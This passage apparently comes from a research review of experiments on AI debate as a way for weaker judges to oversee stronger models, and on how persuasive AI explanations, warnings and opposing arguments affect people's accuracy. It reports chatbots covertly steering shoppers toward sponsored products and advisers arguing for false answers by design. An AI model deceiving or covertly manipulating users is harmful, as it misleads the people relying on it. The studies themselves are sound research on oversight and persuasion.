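Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using passages from the same collection as Wen and colleagues. This time, the AI models could see the passages, which were science-fiction stories, but the judges couldn't. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one.

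| Condition | What the judge saw | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the two answers | 60% |
| Single adviser | One AI arguing for one answer, which was right half the time | 78% |
| Debate | Two AIs arguing for opposite answers over three rounds | 88% |

The debates and the single adviser's arguments had the same total limit of 900 words, so debate's advantage didn't come from giving judges more to read. In some versions, judges could also question the AIs, but this made no difference to their accuracy in the debates.

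Opposition probably helps because an opponent has a reason to quote the sentence in the story that refutes a wrong answer. An adviser defending that answer won't mention the sentence, and a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know to ask about it. Judges with a single adviser most often went wrong because they failed to get the adviser to reveal the key quotations. In debates, the most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

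The judges could also tell whether a quotation was accurate, because software compared each one with the story and marked it as verified if the words matched. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A debater could still quote a sentence out of context, but the opponent could then supply the context. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot.

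When another AI acted as the judge, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it, because the debater with the right answer benefited more. So whether greater persuasive skill leaves an audience worse informed can depend on whether someone equally skilled is arguing for the other side.

The comparison makes single advisers look worse than many real ones, because the adviser was wrong half the time by design. If an adviser is right 95% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will beat the 88% that judges achieved with debates.

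### Debates without a hidden text

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a public dispute rather than on a story that only the debaters had read. The 68 judges assessed factual claims about Covid-19, on which they already had either mainstream or sceptical views, and the AIs had reference sources to cite. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single AI that was right half the time.

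A single adviser could mislead many judges, though here too it was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. When it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the right answer, about half of them abandoned that answer. When it argued for the truth to judges who had started with the wrong answer, about three quarters switched to the right one.

Debate mainly helped judges with mainstream views keep their right answers. These judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point advantage over the adviser was not statistically significant.

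Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, debate little-known developments in science and technology, with no private text to quote from. Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Part of the improvement could be due to guessing. The debate group began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen by almost 9 points if everyone had forgotten their first answer and tossed a coin. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. But two other groups read similar debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from roughly 48% before reading the debate to 59% afterwards, which is clearly above chance.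 Debate without a hidden text therefore seems to help, but much less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where judges scored 28 points higher with a debate than with no help. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues also list earlier failures of debate. In two 2022 experiments by Parrish and colleagues, short debates didn't help people answer questions from the same reading collection. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no private information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a debater who can't recognise the flaw in a wrong answer can't point it out.

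### Persuasive explanations of AI predictions

People often see an AI's conclusion and its reasons without an opposing case. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading level.

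None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Persuasive wording didn't increase this further. People followed the AI less often when its explanation was extremely persuasive than when it was neutral, though this difference wasn't significant.

If an adviser is right 70% of the time, following it more should normally make people more accurate. For example, if explanations led people to follow 10 more of every 100 right predictions and 10 more of every 100 wrong ones, their accuracy would rise by 4 points. Marusich and colleagues saw no clear gain, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The study could also have missed a smaller gain, because it had only 80 people for each kind of explanation.

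People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, but they were no more accurate. They may have spent the time working out whether to trust the exaggerated language rather than whether the student would pass.

### Three different failures

An audience can fail to notice that a claim is false or slanted, notice and be persuaded anyway, or, after a warning, reject true claims along with false ones. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others, or may make them worse.

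People often seem to miss problems in AI persuasion, such as the inaccurate claims in the Oxford and UK AI Security Institute study. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments, with 2,012 participants in total, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products. Only 22.3% of the people whose chatbot was covertly trying to persuade them said they had noticed any bias.

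The shoppers' behaviour is some evidence that people stay persuaded even after learning the truth. When the researchers explained that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, the share who valued their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the vast majority kept it. Keeping the book isn't necessarily a mistake, because a shopper can learn that a chatbot had a motive for recommending a novel and still want to read it. A quiz would be a better test, because someone who keeps a wrong answer after learning that her adviser was lying has clearly made an error.

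People's behaviour can also change without any sign that they have noticed more manipulation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from manipulative tactics in AI conversations, including advance warnings, alerts when a tactic appeared, and steps that made people stop and think. Alerts without the thinking step made people comply less, but these people didn't flag more tactics or report more awareness of them. Judging from the published statistics, about 150 people took part across five conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in awareness.

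### Warnings, opposing arguments and research

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports the largest of these tests of a warning, with 3,208 American participants. Before a political conversation with an AI, some of them read that language models can sound confident without being accurate, can be prompted to persuade, and may present information selectively. The AI then usually argued against the participant's view.

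The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Adding a line disclosing which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

"Half" is a rough figure. The pooled reduction was 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning, probably because the two averages weight the experiments differently. But some of that shift may be ordinary drift in people's answers, which a warning can't prevent. If so, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

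Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes on contested issues, so their result shows that people became harder to persuade but not that they became better at judging arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 85% of an AI's true claims and 55% of its false ones, and a warning lowers both figures by 20 points. They would be harder to persuade but no better at telling true claims from false ones, because the gap between the two figures would still be 30 points.

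| Share of the AI's claims that are true | Correct judgments without a warning | Correct judgments with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 77% | 65% |

The warning prevents as many mistakes as it causes if half the claims are true, but it makes people considerably worse at judging claims if 80% are true. A warning improves accuracy only if it prevents more mistakes about false claims than it causes about true ones. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether their warning also weakens beneficial persuasion, since a suggestion of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive when it corrected misconceptions about economics.

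Opposing arguments can do similar harm when the AI is usually right. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions on subjects such as medicine and contract law with help from a language model. They knew the model was usually right, and its own answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

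Reading both sides made people rely less on the model. A typical participant began by giving the model's answer a 53% chance of being right. After the conversation, this would rise to about 77% if they had read both arguments and about 85% if they hadn't. People who had read both were more accurate when the model was wrong but no more accurate overall, and the experiment didn't show that the arguments helped them tell the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Offering some participants a bonus for questioning the model well made no significant difference.

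In the second study, people could check a model's long answers by researching them online, and half also got the model's guidance on how to do so. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The guidance did not improve accuracy overall. Recchia and colleagues had asked the model to help people check its own claims, so if it got an answer wrong because it had overlooked something, it could also have left that out of its research advice.
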